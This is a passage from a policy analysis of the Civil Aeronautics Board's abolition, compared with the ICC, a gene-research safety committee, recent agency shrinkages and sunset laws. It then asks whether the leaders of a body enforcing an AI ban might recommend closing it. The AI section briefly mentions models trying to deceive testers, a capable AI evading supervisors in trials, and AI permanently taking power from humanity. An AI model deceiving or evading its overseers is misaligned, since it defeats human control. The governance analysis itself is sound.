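| Congressional control (Weingast) | When voters or members turn against the Board | No firm prediction | Only after a signal from Congress | Whatever Congress prefers |
| Ideas (Derthick and Quirk) | When politicians need a remedy and research offers one | Oppose it and lose | Yes, if its leaders are persuaded | No firm prediction |
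| Corrected mistake (Levine) | Once the evidence is convincing | Oppose it and lose | Yes | Abolition, if the agency has no further use |
| Entrepreneurs (Wilson) | When someone sees an opening | Oppose it | Yes, if an entrepreneur leads it | Whatever brings most credit |
| Consumer left (Schiller) | From the late 1960s | Oppose it | No firm prediction | Abolition of agencies that shelter business |
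| Economic crisis (Avent-Holt) | After 1973 | Depends on alliances | No firm prediction | Could be nationalisation |
| What happened | Hearings in 1974–75, law in 1978 | Most opposed it; United broke away early and American late | Yes, but after the hearings | Congress ended route and fare control, closed the Board and moved its other duties |

Stigler's original theory fits the evidence worst, because it gets the outcome wrong and gives no reason to expect chairmen like Robson or Kahn. The best account of how reform began combines Derthick and Quirk with Wilson. Economists had a remedy ready, inflation made politicians want one, and Kennedy saw how he could use it. Peltzman's mechanism helps explain why the airlines could not stay united against him.

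Organised interests explain more about the outcome. Congress abolished the controls on routes and fares, whose defenders had split. It kept subsidies for small towns and, for several more years, antitrust immunity for airlines, both of which still had organised defenders. The Board's closure was less radical than it sounds, because most of the duties that still had supporters survived it.

None of the theories predicts the sunset clause itself. The House added it late to a popular bill, and the clause's author had earlier preferred weaker reform. The clause looks like an accident of drafting that became possible only because reformers had already won the larger argument.

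### Reform without Kahn

By the time Kahn took over in June 1977, the Board had endorsed reform, Carter had campaigned on it, and Kennedy and Cannon had combined their bills. The Senate committee approved the combined bill four months later, before Kahn's boldest orders. Carter intended to start his regulatory reforms with the airlines, so without Kahn he would probably have found another reformer. Cohen, a lawyer who knew little about airlines, later continued the policy and even moved ahead of the schedule in the law.

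A reform law was therefore likely even without Kahn. But his Board pressed the airlines to accept a new law, and it let members of Congress watch fares fall before they voted. Under a more cautious chairman, the airlines might have stayed united for longer, and Congress might have settled for something closer to Levitas's weaker bill. Kahn probably affected the speed and strength of the law more than its direction. He may have had even less to do with the Board's closing date.

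### Kahn without the hearings

The hearings are harder to leave out of the explanation. Henderson thinks it quite conceivable that Congress would not have deregulated the airlines if Kennedy had not hired Breyer. The subcommittee's report also helped to interest Carter in airlines, which led him to appoint Kahn to the Board. Without the hearings, Carter might have started regulatory reform with another industry, and Kahn might have stayed in New York.

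Suppose Carter had appointed Kahn anyway. Kahn arrived wanting fares to follow costs, so he would probably have loosened the rules. But the airlines would have had good reason to sue and to wait for the next chairman, who could have tightened the rules again. There might also have been no bill moving through Congress for Levitas to amend. The Board could stop using its powers, but it could not repeal its own statute or close itself.

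Without Kennedy, Congress would still have had a bill to debate, because the Ford administration was already drafting one in 1975. But that bill kept the Board, and Cannon had little reason to hurry until Kennedy took up an issue under Cannon's jurisdiction. The Board would probably have loosened its rules and continued to exist after Kahn left.

### Which conditions mattered

Five conditions look necessary for what happened, or close to it:

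- People could see the industry working without the agency's rules. Levine thought the examples of California and Texas were probably indispensable in persuading sceptics, because the service the Board protected was visible while the benefits of competition were hypothetical.
- Someone in Congress had a reason to lead, and the chairman with authority over airlines eventually supported him.
- The Board's leaders did not defend its powers. They did not have to ask for abolition, but a chairman like Timm could have given the airlines an official ally and expert arguments against the bill.
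- The opponents were divided, or willing to settle for concessions such as guaranteed flights to small towns.
- Other departments could take over the duties that Congress wanted to keep. Reform did not require this, but abolition did.

Inflation probably ranks just below these causes. Politicians needed some reason to want lower fares urgently, but another reason might have worked. The 1978 upturn, Nader's campaign and Kahn's gift for publicity all helped. It also helped that the pilots' union, ALPA, was weak in Washington and unprepared to defend regulation. ALPA's *Legislative and Political Report* quotes a staff member who arrived in 1977 and blames the union's lack of full-time lobbyists on the long years of regulation, when it had little need of them.

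Henderson lists five factors: research prepared in advance, dissent inside the agency, the consumer movement, Breyer's appointment and the split among the Board's defenders. He thought only the first could easily have been predicted. That is a reason to doubt that the reform could be repeated by following the same steps. Several things had to happen within about four years, and some depended on one senator's choice of Breyer, a law professor.

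This one case is enough to show that an agency's leaders can support losing most of its powers, and that an organised industry can lose. It cannot prove that any of the five conditions was necessary, because we do not know what would have happened without it. The case does allow some comparisons. The economists' arguments were much the same in 1965 and 1975, so they were probably not sufficient. Congress also chose a public takeover for failing railways in the same years that it was moving towards competition for airlines.

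Comparing industries helps explain reform only if the comparison includes industries where reform failed. Derthick and Quirk found important similarities among airlines, trucking and telecommunications, but all three underwent major reform. Industries whose regulators kept their powers might share those similarities.

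## What happened when leaders of other agencies worked to end their own powers?

Federal agencies close more often than most people assume, but few close with their leaders' help. Leaders of the Interstate Commerce Commission and of a committee that oversaw gene research favoured giving up power, as have leaders of the Education Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025. By the start of 2026, only the Interstate Commerce Commission had both lost its main powers and been closed by law, and its leaders had opposed the closure.

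### How often do agencies end?

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of agency closures in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He found that only 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give this as 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies, of which there were about 175. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gives it as 27 out of 421, or about 6 per cent, because that total includes agencies created after 1923.

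Lewis himself found a much higher death rate. Of 426 agencies created after 1945, 251 (59 per cent) no longer existed by the end of 1997. His article wrongly gives the share as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Suppose 100 agencies exist in 1923 and 15 close over the next fifty years, while the government creates another 100 in the 1930s and closes 60 of them by 1950. Kaufman would count 15 closures among 100 agencies, when the true figure is 75 among 200. He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, many of which did work that any government needs. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

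Lewis also used a broad definition of termination. He counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even if many of its staff carried on. The Council on Economic Policy, for example, began in 1973 and was absorbed into an Economic Policy Board a year later. The 59 per cent includes many reorganisations like this, so it does not mean that the government gave up that share of its powers.

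Party politics explained many of the closures. An agency's yearly risk of ending rose by about two-thirds when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive order.

The Board does not fit this pattern well. Democrats controlled the White House and Congress both when it began and when they voted to close it. Its age does not explain its closure either. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency's creation, and the Board lasted more than forty. Lewis did not measure what agency heads wanted, so we need individual cases to learn whether their support makes closure more likely.

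### The Interstate Commerce Commission: fifteen years from reform to closure

The Interstate Commerce Commission is the closest parallel to the Board. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate railways and gave it control of trucking in 1935. A new trucking company needed a certificate, and the commission would consider an application only if no existing company had authority to offer the service. By the 1970s, companies were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for one another's operating rights, according to Moore's *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*. From 1948, truckers could also agree on prices without breaking antitrust law.

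Some trucking, like the Californian airlines, was outside federal price control. Farm produce was exempt from the commission's control, and in the 1950s the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covered frozen fruit and vegetables and dressed poultry. The Department of Agriculture found that average trucking charges then fell by a third for fresh poultry, 36 per cent for frozen poultry, and 19 per cent for frozen fruit and vegetables. Shippers also reported faster deliveries.

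Presidents changed the commission by choosing its members, as they had at the Board. President Ford appointed several commissioners who favoured competition. In June 1975 the commission barred the truckers' price-setting bureaus from protesting when one of their members filed its own rate. At the end of Ford's term it enlarged the zones around major cities where trucking was free of federal control.

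Daniel O'Neal, who became chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission under Carter in 1977, continued in this direction. Derthick and Quirk credit him with making deregulation a commission goal. The commission's annual report for 1979 lists eight members, three of whom had joined that year. One of them was Darius Gaskins, formerly Kahn's chief economist at the Board. Carter made him chairman from January 1980, as The American Presidency Project's *Interstate Commerce Commission Designation of Darius W. Gaskins, Jr., as Chairman* (1979) records.

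Truckers noticed the change before Congress acted. They filed 6,746 applications for new authority in the 1976 financial year and 22,235 in the 1980 financial year, most of which came before Carter signed the Motor Carrier Act on 1 July 1980. Like the airline law, the Act put the burden of proof on a newcomer's rivals, who could no longer meet it just by showing that they would lose business. In 1987, rivals protested only 56 of more than 9,500 applications. The number of licensed trucking companies rose from about 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990.

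*ICC chairman sees railroads as next on the agenda for deregulation* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1980) paraphrases Gaskins as saying that deregulation was "no passing fancy". He expected a railway law within months, and Congress passed one in October. But neither law set a date for closing the commission or ending its remaining control of trucking. Truckers still had to apply for certificates and file their prices. They filed 1.2 million price lists in 1987, three times as many as in 1979, and hardly anyone read them.

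Without an end date, the reform depended on who ran the commission. Reagan's first chairman, Reese Taylor, had the support of the Teamsters and read the 1980 Act more narrowly than Gaskins had. Moore (1982) warned that July of "disturbing signs" that progress in transport might stop or partly reverse. Later commissioners loosened the rules again and went further than the Act required. One of them, Heather Gradison, became chairwoman in 1985. She resigned in 1989 after two Democratic senators opposed giving her another term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Said to Oppose Her*.

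### Why the commission's leaders defended it

Members of Congress had introduced bills to abolish the commission since at least 1970. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that Reagan's officials had taken up the idea in their draft budget for 1987. The budget director was James Miller, whose work with George Douglas had explained the airlines' empty seats. In 1987 the administration sent Congress a bill to end the commission, but the House did not act on it. GAO's *Trucking Deregulation* (1987) examined which trucking duties the government would need to keep.

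*Abolishing a Federal Agency* (Hogue, 2024), a history for the Congressional Research Service, lists the opponents of abolition as the regulated companies and their employees, the chairmen of the relevant committees, and the commission's own leaders. Yet some of those leaders wanted less regulation. The commission's vice chairman, Karen Borlaug Phillips, told Congress that economic regulation of trucking was inefficient, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Keep the Promise To Reinvent Government*. An official can think a rule is useless and still want to keep the agency that administers it, especially if the agency has other work. The commission, for example, also handled disputes between railways and their customers, some of whom had only one railway to use.

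Congress eventually closed the commission by cutting off its money. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee with authority over it, opposed abolition, so the commission's critics used the annual spending bills, which other committees wrote. Their amendments failed in 1993. In June 1994 the House voted to remove all the commission's funding but left in place the laws the commission had to enforce. The Senate's version, which cut the budget by a third, prevailed.

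President Clinton's administration had opposed the House amendment. By January 1995, with Republicans newly in control of Congress, Clinton was citing the commission as an example of a programme the country did not need. Congress then cut the commission's budget by more than half and set aside more than a third of what remained for severance pay and closing costs. Clinton signed the law abolishing the commission on 29 December 1995, three days before most of the law took effect.

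By then, the commission's staff had already shrunk from 2,344 in 1960 to 608 in 1994. Most of its remaining railway work went to a new three-member Surface Transportation Board, which the commission's serving members moved across to run. Many of the trucking duties went elsewhere in the Department of Transportation. The department had wanted no successor agency. Its *Report on the Functions of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (1995) proposed dividing the work among existing offices and noted that the department had already absorbed the Civil Aeronautics Board's aviation duties. Congress made the Surface Transportation Board fully independent in 2015 and gave it five members. The question in the subtitle of one history, *Sunsetting the ICC*, is whether the commission is really dead, which is a fair question for railways.

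*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* compares the Board and the commission with two other agencies that Congress tried to close, the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Endowment for the Arts. Only the arts endowment survived, which the study attributes to an active network of outside supporters, who can lobby for an agency when Congress threatens it. Outside support also helps explain why the commission lasted so long and why it ended. Truckers and railways defended it through the 1980s, but by 1995 many of the larger companies wanted no regulation, and mainly the smaller ones still asked for an independent body.

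### A safety committee that relaxed its own limits

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee dealt with safety, whereas the Board and the commission dealt mainly with prices and competition. The National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, set it up in October 1974. Biologists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had publicly asked other scientists to pause some experiments using this technique until they understood the risks. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

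The institutes issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment, depending on the danger. Some work also required specially weakened bacteria. A university that broke the rules could lose its research grants.

Researchers then looked for the harms that the rules were meant to prevent. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on K-12, the strain of *E. coli* bacteria that most laboratories used. They agreed that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who worked at the institutes, led a more direct test. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

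That experiment covered one virus in one strain, so it could not establish the risk of every combination. Its designers had chosen a case that worried people, though, and they could have found that the danger was real. The institutes relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980 and 1982, and most work with K-12 moved to the lower levels of containment. But in February 1982 the committee rejected a plan by two biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to make the guidelines voluntary.

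By then the committee was also turning to gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes. It reviewed each proposed trial in public, while the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new treatments may be tested and sold, reviewed the same trials in private. In 1996 Harold Varmus, the director of the institutes, proposed abolishing the committee. After objections he kept it, but in 1997 it lost its role in approving individual trials and became mainly a forum for discussing them.

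Two years later an eighteen-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Inquiries later found that researchers across the field had not told the institutes promptly about most of the serious harms in their trials, so officials could not safely treat a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. The government tightened the reporting rules. The committee might not have prevented the death even if it had kept its approval role, since it had discussed the trial in 1995, when it still had that role.

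The final steps relied on more years of evidence. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, studied the question at the institutes' request and recommended in 2013 that the committee review only exceptional trials. The institutes adopted that limit in 2016. In August 2018 their director, Francis Collins, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, Scott Gottlieb, proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to end all of the committee's reviews. They argued that the evidence no longer showed gene therapy's risks to be unusual or unpredictable enough to need special oversight. By then the drug agency had more than 700 active applications for gene-therapy research, and it had approved its first gene therapies in 2017.

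The change took effect in April 2019. The committee got a new name and a new job, advising on emerging biotechnologies. Laboratories still had to follow containment rules, and local biosafety committees still had to review trials.

This is good evidence that an agency in charge of a safety restriction can withdraw it for reasons connected to safety. The institutes ran tests, gained decades of experience and asked an outside body for advice. They also had their own reasons to want looser rules, since they paid for much of the research they were restricting and many of the committee's members were scientists in related fields. Congress debated laws on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, so the institutes could change the guidelines themselves.

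### Leaders appointed to shrink their agencies

Robson and Kahn came to favour deregulation more strongly while in office, whereas the officials who took over the Education Department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025 arrived intending to shrink those agencies.

Republicans had wanted to close the Education Department since soon after Congress created it in 1979. In March 2025 the education secretary, Linda McMahon, announced cuts that would reduce its staff from about 4,100 to about 2,200. President Donald Trump then ordered her to prepare for its closure as far as the law allowed. A federal judge blocked the layoffs in May, but in July the Supreme Court let them go ahead while the case continued. In November McMahon signed agreements for other departments, chiefly Labor, to run many of its programmes. She acknowledged that only Congress could abolish the department.

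The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau polices how banks and lenders treat their customers. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became its acting head in February 2025 and told its staff to stop almost all work. In April its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August. In December the full appeals court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case, which left the block in place. Congress had meanwhile cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half, but had not abolished the bureau.

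Both agencies therefore still existed in law when 2026 began. Democrats had controlled the White House and Congress when each agency began, and Republicans controlled both in 2025. On Lewis's figures, such a complete reversal is the most dangerous position for an agency and more than triples its yearly risk of closure. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats.

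These leaders moved faster than the Board's, and their changes may be easier to undo. A later secretary could hire staff again and end the agreements with other departments, because the laws that created the programmes remain in force. Courts also asked whether officials were still carrying out duties Congress had given them. Kahn's Board had less of this problem because the 1938 Act gave its members wide discretion.

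### What sunset laws have achieved

Most American states have tried some form of closing date for boards or laws, which might seem to solve the problem that kept the Interstate Commerce Commission alive. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Typically, a state board or law comes up for renewal every four to twelve years, after auditors or legislative staff review it.

Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, most of them from 2005 to 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws reviewed (21 per cent). Ohio accounted for 79 of those, largely because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was about 11 per cent.

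| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 |
| Texas | 79 | 14 |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 |
| Eight other states | 105 | 8 |

Some of the agencies that survived changed a great deal. After a review in 2002, Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because it had too few licence-holders to pay for itself. The state then created a committee under its nursing board to keep regulating them.

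Texas estimated that its reviews saved about $784 million over 27 years and cost about $29 million. Such estimates depend on guessing what the state would have spent without the reviews. Baugus and Bose also cite a 2009 comparison by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but that the difference could easily be due to chance. Their publisher, the Mercatus Center, generally favours lighter regulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down the laws' success.

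Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal agencies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that 16 still existed in 2007. The 11 that started with a closing date or a fixed budget lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Boin and colleagues suggest that a closing date may even protect an agency for a while, because critics see no need to attack one that is due to close.

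In 1974, Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates markets in contracts for goods such as grain and oil, and gave it authority for only four years. According to McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, Senator Thomas Eagleton called it "the most messed-up agency in the Government, bar none" during its first review. GAO recommended giving many of the commission's functions to another regulator. Congress renewed it anyway in 1978, and at the next review, in 1982, hardly anyone discussed closing it.

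In 1978 Congress decided to end the Board's main powers and set a date for carrying out that decision. McKinley points out that this was not a normal sunset, because Congress never held a periodic review. In a normal sunset, legislators put off the decision until the date arrives, by which time the agency has had years to gather supporters. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings banks, also closed on schedule, in 1995. It had a limited job and had nearly finished it by then.

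### The cases compared

| | The Board | Interstate Commerce Commission | Recombinant DNA committee | Education Department | Consumer bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Sought less control; asked in 1981 to close early | Loosened trucking rules but opposed abolition | Relaxed limits in steps; the institutes' director ended its gene-therapy reviews | Secretary worked towards closure from 2025 | Acting director tried to cut most staff in 2025 |
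| Outside evidence | Cheaper intrastate airlines | Cheaper transport of exempt farm goods | Laboratory tests, experience from trials and an independent study | Disputed; no trial of doing without it | Disputed; no trial of doing without it |
| Legislature | Ended the main powers and set the closure in one law | Cut its powers by 1980; abolished it in 1995 | Not needed | No law to abolish it by the start of 2026 | Cut its funding limit; no law to abolish it by the start of 2026 |
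| Fixed date | Yes, six years ahead | No, until the 1995 law | No | No | No |
| Home for remaining duties | Mostly the Department of Transportation | Surface Transportation Board and Department of Transportation | Food and Drug Administration and local biosafety committees | Other departments, by agreement | None settled |
| Result | Closed on schedule | Closed 15 years after the main reforms | Lost its reviews and took on a new role | Still open at the start of 2026, with about half its staff | Still open at the start of 2026, with the mass layoffs blocked |

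## Could the leaders of a body enforcing an AI ban come to recommend closing it?

The leaders of such a body could come to recommend closing it, but they would have less evidence than the Board's leaders had, and the public would have more reason to question their motives. A mistake could also be much harder to correct.

As of early December 2026, no government or international organisation appears to have set up a body to enforce a ban on developing certain AI systems. The most direct American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Three weeks earlier, according to Forkast, all members of the G20 had endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators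 just for AI. Any comparison with the Board therefore has to rely on drafts, and a law that passed would probably differ from them.

### The proposals and how each would end

Most of the proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all mental work. Nobody knows exactly what it would take to build it, so several proposals would limit training, in which computers adjust a model through an enormous number of calculations.

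Draft treaties go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which set out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In October 2025, researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement called for a prohibition until there was both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

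A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the largest training runs everywhere, along with research that makes powerful AI easier to build. The halt could last for decades.

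The campaign group ControlAI proposed a three-phase plan in *A Narrow Path*. Governments would first take measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then stabilize the international system, and finally support the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing. It would not ban AI, but it has a sunset clause. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of AI data centres. The newest bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI for a time, according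 to their summary.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What would end it, and who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support; nobody named to judge either |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | A technical body under a US–China council | Possible conditions include years of success in making AI safe and strong controls on misuse; both governments would have to agree to loosen the limits |
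| *A Narrow Path* | International institutions | The first measures should hold for 20 years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | The testing programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |
| Data centre moratorium | Department of Energy | Congress, by passing laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the moratorium |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new cabinet-level department | The pause ends once the department has set rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent, so only a new law could end it |

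Unlike a law with a sunset clause, the data centre moratorium continues if Congress does nothing. To end it, Congress would also have to settle several disputes that have little to do with dangerous AI, such as how to share the industry's profits and whether new data centres create union jobs. An official who became convinced that AI was safe could do little to resolve those disputes.

Most of these drafts would also give an agency's leaders less freedom than Kahn had to loosen rules under existing law. In Scher and colleagues' plan, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments both approved it. The head could thus tighten the rules quickly but not relax them alone. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary would need a joint resolution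 of Congress to redefine which models the law covers.

The head of the Sanders–Casar department would have more influence over the pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The head could therefore prolong the pause by hiring staff and writing rules slowly.

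The Hawley–Blumenthal sunset clause leaves a gap like the one Congress left when it forgot to reassign some of the Board's duties. Only developers that take part in the testing programme may release a powerful model, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The clause ends the programme after seven years but does not mention this condition on releasing models. A court might decide that the condition lapses too, or that nobody can meet it any longer and so nobody may release such a model.

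The bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days and update it every year. Congress had asked the Board the more open question of whether the public interest required it to continue. In the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supporter welcomed the bill as an institutional foundation for governing AI. Some of its backers evidently hope that the programme will grow into something larger before its seven years are over.

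### What evidence could replace the intrastate airlines?

Reformers could point to airlines in California and Texas that already operated without the Board's controls. A worldwide AI ban would deliberately leave no developers outside its controls for such a comparison. Scher and colleagues think the ban has to be worldwide, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

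A national ban would leave other countries free to continue developing AI, and officials could watch what happened there. But a disaster caused by AI in one country might reach every other, whereas cheap flights in California posed no danger to people in Boston. The evidence that the ban was justified could therefore come too late to be useful.

Systems still permitted under a ban could provide safer evidence. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

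The hundredfold range between the two limits would let the body test how well its experts understood AI. They could study models trained with 10^22 and 10^23 operations, then predict in writing how a model trained with 10^24 would behave, including when it would try to deceive its testers. A separate team would train that model and check the predictions. If the predictions repeatedly failed, that would be a strong reason to keep the ban. A long run of successes would show that the experts understood how behaviour changes as models get larger, at least within that range.

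The banned systems would lie outside the range of systems available to study. Scher and colleagues expect much harder safety problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. Economists also had to extend their findings when they used short Californian routes to estimate fares across the country, but airlines were already flying the longer routes and reporting their operating costs.

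The restrictions on research would make the evidence harder to collect. Monitored training could use only techniques on an approved list, and some safety experiments might need techniques that aren't on it. Yet Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the ban could be a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The body would have to permit enough research to build that record.

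The body could also run supervised trials above the ban's limit. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium as the only organisation allowed to develop the most powerful AI. Officials overseeing gene research learned much from deliberate tests on mice, which they could contain. A very capable AI system might evade its supervisors, so a trial meant to measure the danger could cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

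A consortium like this would also have a reason to keep the ban. Its scientists would have exclusive access to the world's most advanced AI, and they would lose that exclusivity if they recommended letting others in. If they reported that the technology was still too dangerous for anyone else, outsiders would find it hard to tell a sincere warning from a defence of their monopoly.

Secrecy would add to this problem. The government published the airlines' costs and traffic, so GAO could repeat an economist's calculation with different assumptions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for classified testing, which is understandable when the results might help someone build a weapon. But few people outside the programme could then check its leaders' reasons for recommending that it continue or close.

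### Who would play the economists' part?

The closest counterparts to the airline economists are the researchers who work on alignment and test models for dangerous abilities. They know the subject best, but AI experts agree much less about the danger than economists agreed about airline fares. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers what would follow if AI came to outperform people at every task. Of those surveyed, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

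The body could also hire people with skills that AI researchers lack. Nuclear safety engineers have experience estimating the chance of very rare accidents, and economists could estimate how much medical progress, income and scientific knowledge the ban was preventing. A body that hired only alignment researchers might measure the danger carefully and never consider what people were giving up to avoid it.

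The body would also recruit from a small group. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research their proposal would restrict. A ban would stop many of them from doing their usual work. Some would want the ban lifted so they could return to their careers, but those most worried about AI would be the most likely to join the body.

People who support an AI ban because they fear catastrophe can later change their minds. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Scholz supports a ban "for the foreseeable future", which leaves room to lift it later. If a leader with his views eventually recommended closing the body that enforced the ban, nobody could reasonably say that the leader had never taken the danger seriously.

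Much would depend on the president, who would nominate the head of the Sanders–Casar department. Presidents changed the Board's direction through their choice of chairmen. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A president with that view might choose a secretary who already intended to close the department, and the secretary's recommendation would then be weak evidence that AI had become safer. A president who had campaigned for the ban might reject any candidate who doubted it.

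In Scher and colleagues' plan, the American and Chinese governments would appoint the technical body's head for four years, renewable once. Their council would decide by consensus, so either government could block a candidate, but neither could dismiss the head alone. This would protect a head who gave unwelcome advice, but less so near the end of the first term, because a head who wanted a second would need both governments' approval.

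Robson and Kahn could expect credit for bringing down fares. The head of a body enforcing an AI ban would face very different incentives. If the head recommended lifting the ban and a disaster followed, people would know whom to blame. But a patient who died for lack of a new drug because the ban lasted ten years too long would never know that AI could have helped discover it. Even a head who did not care about the agency's survival would therefore have a reason to wait.

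### Who would want the ban to end?

The Board protected established airlines from competition, and most of them defended it. When Robson asked for fewer powers in 1976, he was going against most of the industry, so it was hard to suspect him of doing the airlines a favour. A ban on advanced AI, by contrast, would restrain companies that could make a great deal of money from its repeal, so an official who recommended closing the body that enforced it might be giving those companies what they wanted.

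Regulatory capture could lead to the body being closed early. AI companies would have large sums at stake and could pay lobbyists, fund research and offer jobs to officials. The danger from a mistake would be spread over everyone else, and most people would have little time to follow the technical arguments. Stigler's account of why organised companies defeat unorganised consumers fits this case quite well, although he was explaining why regulation persists.

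Some companies could still gain from a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 operations to train, four times their proposed limit. Its owner could keep using it, but a new competitor could not legally train a model on the same scale. The grandfather clause of 1938 favoured existing airlines in a similar way.

The Sanders–Casar bill could create a similar advantage. As Stan explains, after the pause any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. Officials would decide who could enter the industry, much as the Board did with certificates. Companies with charters might press the department to allow more powerful AI while defending the charter system to keep out new rivals.

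The industry is also divided. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A company may accept limits only if they also bind its rivals, and it could quickly stop supporting a ban if it suspected a competitor of cheating.

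Governments would have similar worries. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That shared interest in avoiding development would weaken as experts became more confident about safety. A country better prepared to resume development would want the ban lifted, while a less prepared one might refuse for fear of falling behind. Under a consensus rule, one government's refusal would keep the limits in place even after the scientific case for them no longer held.

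### How small would the risk have to be?

High air fares cost passengers a lot of money, but Congress could stop the loss by changing the law. If deregulation had failed, Congress could have restored some controls, though with difficulty. Some harms from AI, however, might leave nobody able to correct them. Scher and colleagues are most worried about AI systems permanently taking power from humanity, which they think would plausibly lead to human extinction.

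If lifting a restriction brings a benefit *B* but has a chance *p* of causing a disaster with loss *L*, the expected gain from lifting it is *B* − *pL*. Lifting it is worthwhile if this gain is above zero, so *p* must be smaller than *B* ÷ *L*.

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works, and they are not estimates for either case.

| | Benefit | Loss from a disaster | Lift if the chance of disaster is below |
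|---|---|---|---|
| Ending airline controls | 100 | 200 | 50 per cent |
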